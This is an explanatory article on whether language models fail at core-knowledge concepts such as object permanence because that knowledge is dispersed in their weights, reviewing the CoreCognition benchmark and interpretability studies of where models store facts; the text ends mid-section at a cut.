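# Why language models retrieve distinctive facts more easily than basic concepts such as object permanence

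## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn a huge number of facts by being trained to predict text. Any of them can give the year in which the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War. Many do far worse at a task people find effortless, which is finding a ball hidden under one of three identical cups after the cups trade places a few times. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) tested multimodal models (language models that also take images or video as input) on this kind of task, using clips with three objects and five swaps. All the existing models scored close to one in three, the rate expected from guessing. Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored 34%.

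In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025) suggested that language models retrieve distinctive facts easily because each fact is tied to particular names or cues and stored in a cluster inside the network. In their account, a basic concept, such as the idea that hidden objects still exist, appears in almost everything the network learns from, so its traces are scattered and the model cannot bring them together to reason with. The proposal has no settled name, so it is called "the dispersal hypothesis" here.

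Roboticists noticed the underlying mismatch decades earlier. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get a computer to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. A common explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over many millions of years, while arithmetic is very recent, so people find the older skills effortless and overlook how complex they are. Luo and colleagues apply the paradox to language models, citing GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, which made mistakes in single-digit counting but did well on problem sets that challenge professional mathematicians. They connect it with the familiar complaint that small changes to a task can make a model perform much worse. They attribute both problems to models having complex abilities without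 the simple ones that people build them on.

### Weights, activations and representations

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. To process a question, the program splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers it receives, then passes the result to the next layer. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The model computes new activations for each question using the same weights.

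During training, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its error is −log p, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Whether a sentence is about the year 1648 or a cat reappearing from behind a sofa, the algorithm makes small adjustments to the same set of weights rather than storing the fact under a heading.

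How such a network represents things is an old question in connectionism, the research tradition that models thinking with neural networks. In a local representation, one unit stands for one item, so eight on/off units can represent eight items. In a distributed representation, many units take part in each item and each unit takes part in many items, so eight units can form 2⁸, or 256, patterns. But no single unit identifies an item, and changing one weight can disturb many items at once. Language models rely heavily on distributed representations, so the contrast Luo and colleagues draw is one of degree, between knowledge that is relatively concentrated and knowledge that is relatively spread out.

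### Core knowledge and object permanence

Basic concepts such as object permanence belong to what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the early-developing human understanding of objects, space, number, actions and other people. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, divides core knowledge into six systems, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry, and describes them as automatic, unconscious and active throughout life. People are rarely aware of relying on these systems and so seldom write about them, which matters for a machine that learns from writing. Spelke holds that the systems function from birth, while Luo and colleagues leave open whether core knowledge is innate or only develops early.

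Object permanence is the understanding that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. Jean Piaget put its beginnings at about nine months, because younger infants will not lift a cloth to reach a toy underneath. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, found signs of it much earlier. In their study, 21 infants of about five months looked longer when a rising screen swung through the space where a hidden box stood than when it stopped against the box. A control group, which saw the box outside the screen's path, showed no overall preference. The finding is still disputed. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, reran the rotating screen experiment with extra conditions and concluded that the novelty or familiarity of the displays drove the infants' looking.

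In 1985, Baillargeon and her co-authors had to explain why infants who grasp that a hidden toy exists do not search for it. They proposed that the infants have the knowledge but cannot yet coordinate the two actions needed to use it, removing the cover and then reaching. The debate over language models involves a closely parallel distinction between encoding, which is the storage of information in the weights whether or not the model can produce it when asked, and access, which is the model's ability to use that information to answer a given question.

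A shell game requires both following a moving object and treating it as still there when hidden. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026), a study of models that predict video, draws on the infant literature to separate these two skills. Most of the models that Liu and Lee tested located the ball almost perfectly when the cups were not swapped, but accuracy dropped steeply after a single swap. Even the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of object permanence, because a model can achieve them by reporting where the ball was last visible.

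### The argument in "Buried too deeply"

Luo and colleagues consider three reasons why a network trained on most of the internet might still lack knowledge that infants have. One is that core knowledge depends on faculties wired into the brain before birth, which a general-purpose network does not have. They call this argument "inconclusive at best", because abilities that look innate may only develop early, and even if people do rely on built-in machinery, other systems might learn the same things from data. Another possible reason is the order of learning. Children first learn simple things through their senses and then build on them, whereas a language model is trained on elementary and abstract material mixed together, so it has no foundation for the abstract material.

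The remaining candidate is the dispersal hypothesis, which, unlike the other two, allows that the model may already hold the knowledge. Luo and colleagues start from a premise in connectionist writing of the 1980s and early 1990s that the larger a distributed network is, the harder and more resource-intensive it becomes to retrieve any given piece of knowledge for reasoning. They say this difficulty largely spares the details that complex tasks require, such as a specific historical event or the recipe for a particular dish, because the patterns for them are "likely clustered within the network". A basic concept has no such cluster because countless training samples illustrate it "with roughly the same level of salience" and none explicitly reinforces it. It therefore never becomes attached to a distinguishable pattern that a question could call up. Even if scaling gives a model enough data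 and computing power to encode the concept, the model still cannot use it because the concept's structure is too dispersed across the parameters.

The concept they choose as an illustration is perceptual constancy, the principle that an object stays the same while its appearance to the senses changes. The choice is awkward because perceptual constancy was one of only two low-level abilities on the CoreCognition benchmark whose gains from model size did not lag significantly behind those of the high-level ones. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced this benchmark in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*. The section's title is also awkward, because it uses the phrase "buried too deeply" from the philosopher David Chalmers, who raised that possibility in 1990 to say that his experiment had shown the opposite and that a network could directly use the structure implicit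 in distributed patterns.

Li and colleagues, including Luo and Deng, restate the hypothesis in their benchmark paper to interpret one result, again using historical events as the contrast. Most of the prompts they tried made no difference, but one that described the relevant concept before asking the question raised accuracy by over 6%. They suggest that the description may act as a retrieval cue for knowledge that is otherwise scattered. It might also supply a premise the model lacked or clarify what kind of question it is, and this result alone can't show which explanation is right.

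The idea that facts sit in clusters while basic concepts lie scattered is a conjecture, and the wording ("likely", "may") presents it as one. The same is true of the further idea that the scattering blocks the use of those concepts. Neither paper measured any weights. Luo and colleagues argue from philosophy and the older connectionist literature, and CoreCognition scores answers. Luo and colleagues also do not commit to the hypothesis over its two competitors. Their abstract blames the absence of core knowledge, which fits poorly with the idea that the knowledge is present but inaccessible.

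They propose generating training data in bulk from classic developmental experiments, varying the surface details so that the basic concepts stand out. This ought to help whether the original model held the concept in scattered form or did not hold it at all, so the remedy does not depend on which explanation is right. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), again including Luo and Deng, tested the approach in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*. They trained a video-generating model on 1.5 million synthetic clips about hidden objects and solid ones. In blind comparisons by human raters, it ranked first among the four models that continue a given clip and third among all fourteen. They caution that the models also differ in architecture, so the result cannot be credited to the training alone. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026), Luo, Li and Deng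 test whether models grasp that quantities stay the same when their appearance changes. Their preliminary look inside the models suggests a different cause of failure, which is that the models encode the images too coarsely.

### Four claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the rest.

1. The deficit claim: models do worse on basic concepts than on high-level tasks.
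2. The storage claim: networks store distinctive facts compactly and regularities diffusely. A regularity is a pattern that holds across very many situations and that people seldom state, such as the persistence of hidden objects.
3. The access claim: diffuse storage is what prevents a model from using a regularity when a question calls for it.
4. The scale claim: scale alone does not cure the problem. Scale alone means more parameters, data or training compute, with the architecture, the kind of data and the training method unchanged.

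Test scores alone can settle the deficit claim, but testing the storage claim requires measuring the network's weights. The access claim is the hardest to test because it is causal. Even if models were found to store object permanence diffusely and also fail tests of it, the failure might come from poor vision or the difficulty of following five swaps. For a convincing test, researchers would need to change how compactly a network stores a concept, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the model gets better at using it.

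Grammar is evidence against a strong version of the access claim. Billions of English sentences illustrate subject–verb agreement, all about equally well, and hardly any state the rule. "Buried too deeply" implies that agreement should be among the hardest things for a model to retrieve, yet models almost always apply it correctly. So being widespread and rarely stated is not enough to put a regularity out of a model's reach. A defender could reply that predicting the next word constantly requires agreement, so training rewards its use directly, whereas text prediction seldom requires the kind of reasoning about hidden objects that depends on object permanence. That reply is reasonable, but it explains the difficulty by how often training uses the knowledge rather than by how widely the knowledge is spread.

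The claim about scale also has a weaker and a stronger version. Luo and colleagues say that growth does not make core knowledge usable. Their stronger premise is that retrieving it gets harder as networks grow. If that effect dominated, scores on basic concepts would fall with size instead of rising slowly.

### Stating a principle, and three senses of "dispersed"

A chatbot that can define object permanence, credit it to Piaget and confirm that a ball behind a sofa still exists may still fail to apply the principle to a scene. Applying it means taking the ball into account when describing what happens next, even if nobody has mentioned it. The definition is itself a distinctive fact, associated with a technical name, a famous psychologist and a textbook chapter. On the dispersal hypothesis, a model should therefore recall the definition easily and still lose track of the ball. A correct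 definition is thus no evidence against the hypothesis, which has to be tested on whether models apply the principle.

"Dispersed" is the more ambiguous word, because it can describe training data, weights or activations. A concept is dispersed in the training data when a great many examples illustrate it and none stands out. It is dispersed in the weights when the network's knowledge of it depends a little on very many parameters and not much on any small group. It is dispersed in the activations when many units represent it at once while the network processes an input. Luo and colleagues begin with concepts spread over "numerous samples in the dataset" and end with concepts spread over the parameters, and the passage they quote from Chalmers is about patterns of activation.

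Spreading information across many activations does not in itself make it hard to access. Suppose a layer has n units with activations h₁ to hₙ, and the sum w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ is high when a hidden object is present and low when there is none. The information is spread across all n units, but the next layer can recover it with one weighted sum, which is an operation it performs anyway.

The step from data to weights is just as uncertain. A date that occurs in three documents still changes many weights slightly. A pattern that recurs in millions of documents repeatedly pushes the weights in much the same direction, and it could end up in a compact mechanism that the network uses all the time or spread across the whole network, as in the storage claim. We would have to measure which happens. Luo and colleagues move from the pattern being dispersed across documents to its being dispersed across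 weights, but they give no argument that would settle the question.

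## Do models do worse on basic concepts than on high-level tasks?

Most of the evidence that models do worse on basic concepts than on high-level tasks comes from CoreCognition. Li and colleagues asked 230 multimodal models questions about pictures and videos, under 11 prompting conditions, and compared their scores with human scores. The models did well on abilities that people develop late and badly on several that people develop early. The scores are from models of 2024 and early 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and do not describe the models in use now.

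### Twelve abilities and 1,503 questions

The benchmark covers twelve abilities, which Li and colleagues sort by Piaget's stages of child development. Five belong to the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about age two: boundary (seeing where one object ends and another begins), continuity, object permanence, spatiality and perceptual constancy. Four belong to the concrete operational stage, which starts at about seven: intuitive physics, perspective-taking, conservation of quantity, and hierarchical relations (for example, all roses are flowers but not all flowers are roses). Li and colleagues call these nine abilities low-level. The three high-level abilities belong to the formal operational stage, which starts at about eleven: understanding people's intentions, mechanical reasoning and choosing tools.

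In a typical perspective-taking question, a model sees a doll facing some cans and has to say which can is furthest to the right from the doll's point of view. For tool use, it has to pick the object that would help someone find socks under a bed. For intentions, it has to work out what a person in a photograph is trying to do, and the answer choices include "clean the fish tank" and "swim at home".

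The benchmark grew out of *CogDevelop2K* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which had 2,519 questions and 46 models. According to the *CoreCognition* dataset card, the current set of 1,503 consists of 1,423 ordinary questions and 80 from a separate experiment called Concept Hacking. The 11 conditions are ten prompts and one condition with no prompt, which gives 2,530 combinations of model and condition. The models whose size is public range from 1 billion to 110 billion parameters. Li and colleagues dropped 12 models from the analysis because at least a fifth of their replies could not be matched to any answer option.

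The human scores come from adults, not infants. For the 2024 version, Li and colleagues recruited 22 Chinese college students who were proficient in English and told them to skip any question that was ambiguous or too complicated to answer in 90 seconds. The models could not skip questions, and a reply that matched none of the answers counted as wrong.

### Correcting for guessing

Some abilities are tested with more true/false questions than others, and a model that guesses will get about half of those right. Li and colleagues correct for this by dividing a model's accuracy on each ability by the accuracy expected from guessing. They also ask each multiple-choice question several times with the options in a different order and score the model by the share of correct answers, so that a tendency to pick option A doesn't raise its score.

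Dividing by chance overcorrects. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, with probability c of guessing right. Its accuracy is then

a = k + (1 − k)c.

If the model knows half the answers and guesses the rest, it scores 75% on true/false questions and 62.5% on questions with four options. Dividing by chance turns these into 1.5 and 2.5. So for the same level of knowledge, raw accuracy is higher on abilities with many true/false questions, while the corrected score is higher on abilities with many four-option questions. The formula (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is accuracy and c is chance, would have recovered k, the share of answers the model knows, exactly.

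Li and colleagues report both measures and find a similar rise from low-level to high-level abilities in each. Since the two measures are biased in opposite directions, guessing rates alone are unlikely to have produced the gap.

### How large is the gap?

These are the scores, in percent and before any correction for guessing, on two low-level abilities (permanence and perspective-taking) and two high-level ones.

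| | Object permanence | Perspective-taking | Intentions | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 88.10 | 91.99 | 81.98 | 91.87 |
| GPT-4o | 52.86 | 43.06 | 85.20 | 96.91 |
| o1 | 57.03 | 55.21 | 87.54 | 98.16 |

Both models beat the human average on intentions and tools, and trailed it by more than 30 points on permanence and perspective-taking.

In Li and colleagues' results table, humans average 86.98, GPT-4o 69.25 and o1 74.91, so the models fall short of humans by 17.73 and 12.07 points. Li and colleagues report larger average gaps of 21.57 and 15.91 points, which don't match the table because they would require a human mean of 90.82. These figures remain in the conference version and may be left over from an earlier draft.

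The means also cover all twelve abilities, although Li and colleagues cite the gaps as evidence about the low-level ones. The deficit is clearer when the two groups are averaged separately, with each ability weighted equally. On the nine low-level abilities, humans average 84.8%, GPT-4o 64.7% and o1 70.4%, so GPT-4o is 20 points behind people and o1 is 14 points behind. On the three high-level abilities, humans average 87.2%, GPT-4o 86.5% and o1 90.3%, so GPT-4o is less than one point behind and o1 is 3 points ahead.

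The shortfall varies across the low-level concepts. GPT-4o slightly outscored people on boundary, and o1 outscored them on hierarchical relations. Generally stronger models did not reliably do better on permanence. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.43%, while VLAA-Thinker, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 60.92%.

Seven of the 30 models in the results table score between 55% and 83% on perspective-taking but only between 24% and 35% on intentions, the opposite of the pattern in the other models. Li and colleagues do not comment on this. Swapping the two scores for these seven models would bring them into line with the rest, so the pattern may come from a mistake in compiling the table. The difference in ability could also be real, in which case it is not true that models in general fail at perspective-taking.

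The scores have also changed between versions. On Li and colleagues' conference poster, which uses older results, GPT-4o gets 10.70% on perspective-taking, about a quarter of its score in the paper, and 57.14% on permanence, slightly higher than in the paper. Large gaps like the 20 points above would probably remain despite such changes, but a difference of a few points between two abilities means little.

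### Differences between the questions

The low-level and high-level questions differ in format as well as in the age at which children master the ability. Tool-use questions need only still pictures, whereas many permanence and conservation questions need a video, or a series of frames for models that cannot take video. Fewer than ten of the permanence questions use a single image. Li and colleagues checked models that accept only single images and found the same overall pattern, but they acknowledge that the single-image questions cannot assess permanence. It is therefore hard to tell whether models do poorly on permanence, the ability most central to the dispersal hypothesis, because they have a weak grasp of the concept or because they have trouble following events across frames.

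The pictures also come from different sources. For many of the low-level abilities, Li and colleagues built scenes from cups, cloths, pillows and coins, or generated them with a physics simulator. For the high-level abilities, they mostly used existing online material, including photographs from Reddit and Quora for intentions and physics problem sets for mechanical reasoning. Models may have seen some of that material in training, along with people's comments on it. Hierarchical relations counts as a low-level ability but also relies on online pictures. Its scores correlate with those of the high-level abilities, and it improves with model size about as much as they do. We would expect this if familiar material mattered more than developmental stage, but one ability is too little evidence to be sure.

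Li and colleagues also deliberately made the questions harder than the infant experiments, reasoning that the models have adult-level knowledge. Even adults, who certainly understand that hidden objects still exist, missed about one permanence question in eight. Their errors must have other causes, such as unclear wording, a confusing picture or a lapse of attention, and some of the models' errors probably do too.

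A bigger problem for the dispersal hypothesis is that CoreCognition has no group of questions about distinctive facts. Luo and colleagues contrast basic concepts with historical events and recipes, but CoreCognition's high-level questions are about intentions, machines and tools. The fact that a flashlight helps under a dark bed is a regularity, tied to no particular name or date. If the hypothesis were right, models would store it diffusely and have trouble using it, yet they did best on tool use. Perhaps people write about what tools are for more often than about what happens to hidden objects. That would explain the result without any difference in how the network stores the two kinds of knowledge.

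Classifying intentions as high-level is also debatable. Spelke's core systems include agents and social beings, so on her account CoreCognition puts part of core knowledge in the group where models do well. Li and colleagues instead base the classification on the age at which children fully understand other people's intentions, which they put at about twelve.

### Model size

To estimate the effect of model size, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line for each ability, relating accuracy to the logarithm of the number of parameters. The slope shows how much accuracy rises as models get larger. It was significantly smaller than the high-level group's slope for seven of the nine low-level abilities, all except perceptual constancy and hierarchical relations. Accuracy on perspective-taking fell as models got larger. Li and colleagues attribute this to an egocentric bias that grows with model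 size, but they did not measure that bias separately.

Guessing distorts the comparison of slopes as well as the comparison of scores. In the formula above, an increase in k raises accuracy by (1 − c) times as much, which is half on true/false questions and three quarters on four-option questions. Equal growth in knowledge would thus look a third slower on an ability tested only with true/false questions than on one tested only with four-option questions. Ceiling effects bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The best models score close to 100% on tool use, which leaves little room to improve and makes the high-level slope look smaller than it might otherwise.

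Model size is also confounded with model family. The small and large models come from different companies, were released at different times, and differ in their training data and image-processing components. Li and colleagues got similar results when they analyzed single-image, multi-image and video models separately, but each group still mixes many families.

Comparing larger and smaller models from the same company removes some of this confusion, and the results table includes two such pairs. GPT-4o scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o-mini on permanence and 9 points higher on intentions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the lighter Gemini 1.5 Flash by 12 points on permanence and 2 on intentions. On perspective-taking, the models in each pair scored within about two points of each other. In both pairs, the larger model gained more on permanence than on understanding intentions, which is supposed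 to improve with scale. But two pairs are far too few to overturn a regression on more than 200 models, especially as the companies do not publish the models' sizes.

The regression supports the weaker claim about scale, that growth helps models less on basic concepts than on high-level tasks. It gives little support to the stronger claim that basic concepts get harder to retrieve as networks grow, because perspective-taking is the only ability that Li and colleagues single out as declining. Results from newer models, covered later in the discussion of scale, bear on both claims.

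### Correlations between abilities

If high-level abilities are built on low-level ones, a model that is good at one should tend to be good at the other. Li and colleagues tested this by correlating the models' scores on each pair of abilities. Several of the high-level abilities correlated strongly with each other, with coefficients above 0.65. Permanence, spatiality, continuity, perspective-taking, conservation and intuitive physics correlated only weakly with most of the high-level abilities, with many coefficients below 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack the "developmental scaffolding" found in people.

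Weak correlations can also come from noisy tests. If two tests have reliabilities R₁ and R₂ (the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models), the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(R₁R₂). With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.45. An ability that Li and colleagues measured with few or confusing questions would correlate weakly with the others even if they depended on it.

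Li and colleagues also compared the models' CoreCognition scores with the same models' results on 26 public benchmarks and on nine higher-level abilities from another test suite, SEED-Bench. Except for perspective-taking and intuitive physics, the core abilities strongly predicted nearly all of these results, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that low-level abilities are disconnected from the rest. Permanence scores therefore correlate with results on other groups' tests but barely correlate with scores on Li and colleagues' own high-level questions. General model quality could explain the first correlation, since better models tend to do better at most things. Neither correlation establishes that one ability depends on another, and Li and colleagues list causal tests of dependency as future work in their conference slides.

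Correlations among the basic abilities can help test the dispersal hypothesis. If diffuse storage held all of these abilities back to a degree that varied from model to model, their scores should rise and fall together. Li and colleagues found that the early stages mostly lack the strong correlations they saw among the high-level abilities. Noise may be hiding the correlations, but the simpler explanation is that models fail at different basic abilities for different reasons.

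### Does thinking help?

Thinking, the intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer, could help it retrieve a relevant principle. Li and colleagues compared models that think with counterparts trained to answer directly. Of the twelve abilities tested, only perspective-taking showed a significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05, and the thinking models did worse on it (p = 0.004). They did better on perceptual constancy, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.067).

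This counts mildly against the retrieval explanation. If a basic concept is in the network and needs only a cue, we might expect a reasoning model to supply the cue itself at least sometimes. But the model might also fail to identify which principle the question calls for, or reason correctly about a picture it has misread. The comparison also used early open reasoning models, such as QVQ-72B and Kimi-VL, which include most of the models with the reversed scores on perspective-taking and intentions. If the columns for those models are wrong, the one significant result could be wrong too.

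### Concept Hacking

A model with a high score may not understand the concept. It may instead have learned the usual answer from many similar pictures. To test for this, Li and colleagues ran an experiment called Concept Hacking. They made a second version of each of 45 questions, keeping the wording but changing one detail of the picture to reverse the right answer.

One pair of pictures shows a bridge running out over the sea. In the original, the bridge is the same width all the way and only looks narrower in the distance. The question is whether its actual width stays the same from near to far, and the right answer is yes. For the second picture, Li and colleagues changed the bridge so that it really tapers, which makes the right answer no, and kept the viewing angle and surroundings the same.

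There are four possible outcomes, and Li and colleagues interpret them as follows:

| Original bridge | Tapering bridge | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right ("yes") | Right ("no") | The model has the core knowledge |
| Right ("yes") | Wrong ("yes") | The model relies on a shortcut |
| Wrong ("no") | Right ("no") | The model lacks the core knowledge and is right about the second picture by luck |
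| Wrong ("no") | Wrong ("yes") | The model lacks the core knowledge |

GPT-4o answered yes both times. It explained that the tapering bridge's converging lines "create an illusion of decreasing width". It also gave the same answer to both versions in each of the other three pairs on the poster. In one of these pairs, the question was whether a big ball or a small one would land first. GPT-4o answered that they would land together, even when the picture had been changed so that the big one would land first.

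Across all 45 pairs, many models did well on the altered pictures and worse than chance on the originals. Others, including GPT-4o, showed the opposite pattern. Most scored above chance on both but well below people, and larger models were not consistently better. An earlier summary, *Evaluating Multi-modal Language Models Through Concept Hacking*, reports similar results for 209 models.

The answers are not enough to justify the labels in the last column. On a yes/no question, a model that gives the same answer to both pictures will get exactly one right. It is labelled as relying on a shortcut if it gives the usual answer, and as lacking core knowledge if it gives the other. In both cases, the cause might be that it cannot see the difference between the pictures. Telling a tapering bridge from one that recedes into the distance takes fairly precise vision. A model without it has to guess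 from what is normally true of bridges, which would be sensible even for someone who understood perspective perfectly well.

GPT-4o's mistake is also not the kind that the dispersal hypothesis predicts. The model retrieved the principle of perceptual constancy without a reminder, then applied it where it did not hold. Luo and colleagues could still argue that GPT-4o retrieved only a textbook point about perspective, stored as a distinctive fact, and that the working concept remained inaccessible. The answers alone are equally consistent with that explanation and with the model having the concept but misjudging the picture.

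The 45 pairs cover only the nine low-level abilities. Li and colleagues did not alter the questions about tools, intentions or machines, so it is unknown whether the models would still score high on altered versions. If their high scores on the original questions also depend on familiar patterns, the true gap between low-level and high-level abilities is smaller than the benchmark scores indicate.

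### Describing the concept first

The only result Li and colleagues offer for the retrieval explanation is a gain of over 6% from the prompt describing the concept. That prompt beat all the others, including an instruction to think step by step, the promise of a $200 tip and a warning about penalties for wrong answers.

One of the permanence questions shows how such a description could help by clarifying the question, without helping the model retrieve the concept. The question is "Is there a die in the last image?", and the right answer is yes. If the die is hidden by then, someone who thinks the question is about what is visible will answer no, even if they know the die still exists. A reminder that objects continue to exist when hidden makes it clear that hidden objects count. Human participants may guess this from the style of the test, but a model may not.

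Another prompt told the model that it was an expert on cognitive science and familiar with the concept, which the prompt named but did not describe. According to the dispersal hypothesis, a distinctive cue such as a name should make knowledge easy to find, yet this prompt helped accuracy less than the description did. The description's extra benefit seems to come from its content, which fits the idea that it supplies a premise or clarifies the task. The retrieval explanation could still be right if the name leads only to the textbook definition and the fuller wording reaches the scattered knowledge behind it, but the experiment does not test this.

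Li and colleagues also found that the gap between low-level and high-level abilities held under every type of prompt, including prompts that described the concept. If the gap came mainly from difficulty in retrieving basic concepts, and the description overcame that difficulty, the gap should have narrowed considerably. Either the description is a poor cue or something else causes most of the gap.

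A better experiment would vary the description, giving one group of models the principle, another an equally long explanation of how to read the question, and a third a description of an unrelated concept. Researchers would then compare the gains on basic concepts with the gains on tools and intentions. If only the principle helped, and mainly on basic concepts, that would fit the retrieval explanation. But a model that had never learned the principle would benefit in the same way, so researchers would have to look inside the network to tell whether the model had failed to retrieve the principle or had never learned it.

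## Where in a network is a distinctive fact stored?

To find out where a network stores a fact, researchers switch off parts of a model, copy activations from one run into another, or rewrite weights, and check whether the model still gives the right answer. Nearly all of this work uses simple facts with a subject, a relation and an answer, such as France, capital and Paris. Luo and colleagues suppose that distinctive facts like these form clusters, so the experiments bear directly on the first half of the storage claim.

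### From "France" to "Paris"

Almost all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists in two steps. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) processes each token's list separately. Both steps add their results to the existing numbers rather than replacing them, so information builds up from layer to layer.

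*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarizes a widely shared account of how a model completes a prompt such as "The capital of France is". If a name spans several tokens, as "Michael Jordan" does, early attention layers gather information about it at its last token. Early feed-forward layers then enrich the subject's representation, so the numbers at "France" encode many facts about the country, including its capital. Attention also brings the relation, "capital of", to the last token of the prompt. Later layers then extract the attribute that fits the relation, and the model gives "Paris" a high probability.

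### Feed-forward layers as memories

The enrichment step is where most researchers have looked for stored facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that a feed-forward layer has the same mathematical form as a memory with keys and values:

output = Σᵢ (match with key i) × (value i).

Each key and each value is a list of weights. To get the match, the layer multiplies the input by the key, number by number, adds up the products, and sets any negative total to zero. Researchers usually call a key together with its value a neuron in such a layer.

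Suppose a layer has only two memories. The first has the key (2, −1), and its value adds 3 points to "Paris". The second has the key (−1, 2), and its value adds 3 points to "Tokyo".

| Input | Match with key 1 | Match with key 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| France = (1, 0) | 2 | −1, set to 0 | 6 points for Paris |
| Japan = (0, 1) | −1, set to 0 | 2 | 6 points for Tokyo |

Here each fact is stored in its own memory, so deleting the first would erase the capital of France without affecting Japan's. But the formula also allows a fact to be spread across several memories. Suppose France matches two keys with a strength of 1 each. One value adds 3 points to Lyon and 2 to Paris, and the other adds 3 to London and 2 to Paris. The total is 4 for Paris and 3 each for Lyon and London, so Paris scores highest even though it comes second in both memories.

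Geva and colleagues found that real layers usually work more like the second arrangement. In their 16-layer model, each layer had 4,096 memories, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of them. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every one of its memories. Graduate students examined the texts that most strongly activated each of 160 keys and found at least one recognizable pattern for every key. The patterns were features such as a sentence ending in a range of times or a passage being about television shows, not individual facts.

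### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons behind particular facts. They gave BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept only the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 of the network's 36,864 neurons per fact.

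That number is weaker evidence of compact storage than it looks, because it comes largely from the method. Dai and colleagues adjusted their cut-off until the average was between two and five neurons. Silencing the neurons is a better test. When they did this, the probability of the right answer fell by only 29% on average, so the rest of the network could evidently still produce most of that probability.

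### Causal tracing and rank-one editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, made the best-known case that facts have a location. They argued that recall depends on a localized computation in the feed-forward layers, and supported this with two methods. The first, causal tracing, compares three runs of the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is located in the city of":

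1. In the clean run, the model answers normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the subject is.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the saved activations at one token and one layer, or a few neighboring layers.

The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowers the probability from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoring a layer could raise it substantially. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer maps the effect across the network. The feed-forward layers with large effects tend to be the early to middle ones, at the last token of the subject.

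A large effect means that the restored activations carry enough information to recover the answer. The weights of that layer still may not hold the fact, because the layer's activations depend on what earlier layers computed. A small effect is also ambiguous, since a layer may contribute only in combination with others.

Meng and colleagues therefore also tested the weights, using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which writes one new key and value into a chosen feed-forward layer. If W is the matrix that holds the layer's values, ROME replaces it with W + abᵀ, where a and b are lists of numbers. For an input h to that matrix, the output changes by a × (b · h). ROME sets b so that b · h is large for the Space Needle and small for other subjects, and sets a so that the model gives a new answer, such as Paris. The edits still worked when the wording changed, and they stayed specific to the subject.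 However, replacing a fact by changing one layer does not by itself show that the fact was stored in that layer.

### Editing works almost everywhere

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best at the layers where the tracing effect is largest, as they should if tracing reveals where the model stores a fact. They traced 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and edited them at several layers. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

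These figures are so lopsided partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little for tracing to predict. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained less of the variation in those tests, but tracing still accounted for at most another 3.2%.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They think causal tracing can identify where activations carry the information, but not where changing the weights will alter the answer. The result matters for the dispersal hypothesis because it removes what looked like the best evidence that a fact has one location. A successful edit at layer 6 is weak evidence that the fact was originally stored there, since an edit at layer 17 would probably have worked too.

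### Looking up an athlete's sport

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to work out exactly how a network turns a name into a fact. Their paper, *Fact Finding*, studies how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They found the same broad stages as in the France example. Attention layers 0 and 1 assemble the name, feed-forward layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and a few later attention units move the answer to the end of the prompt. The lookup depends only on the name, not on the text before it.

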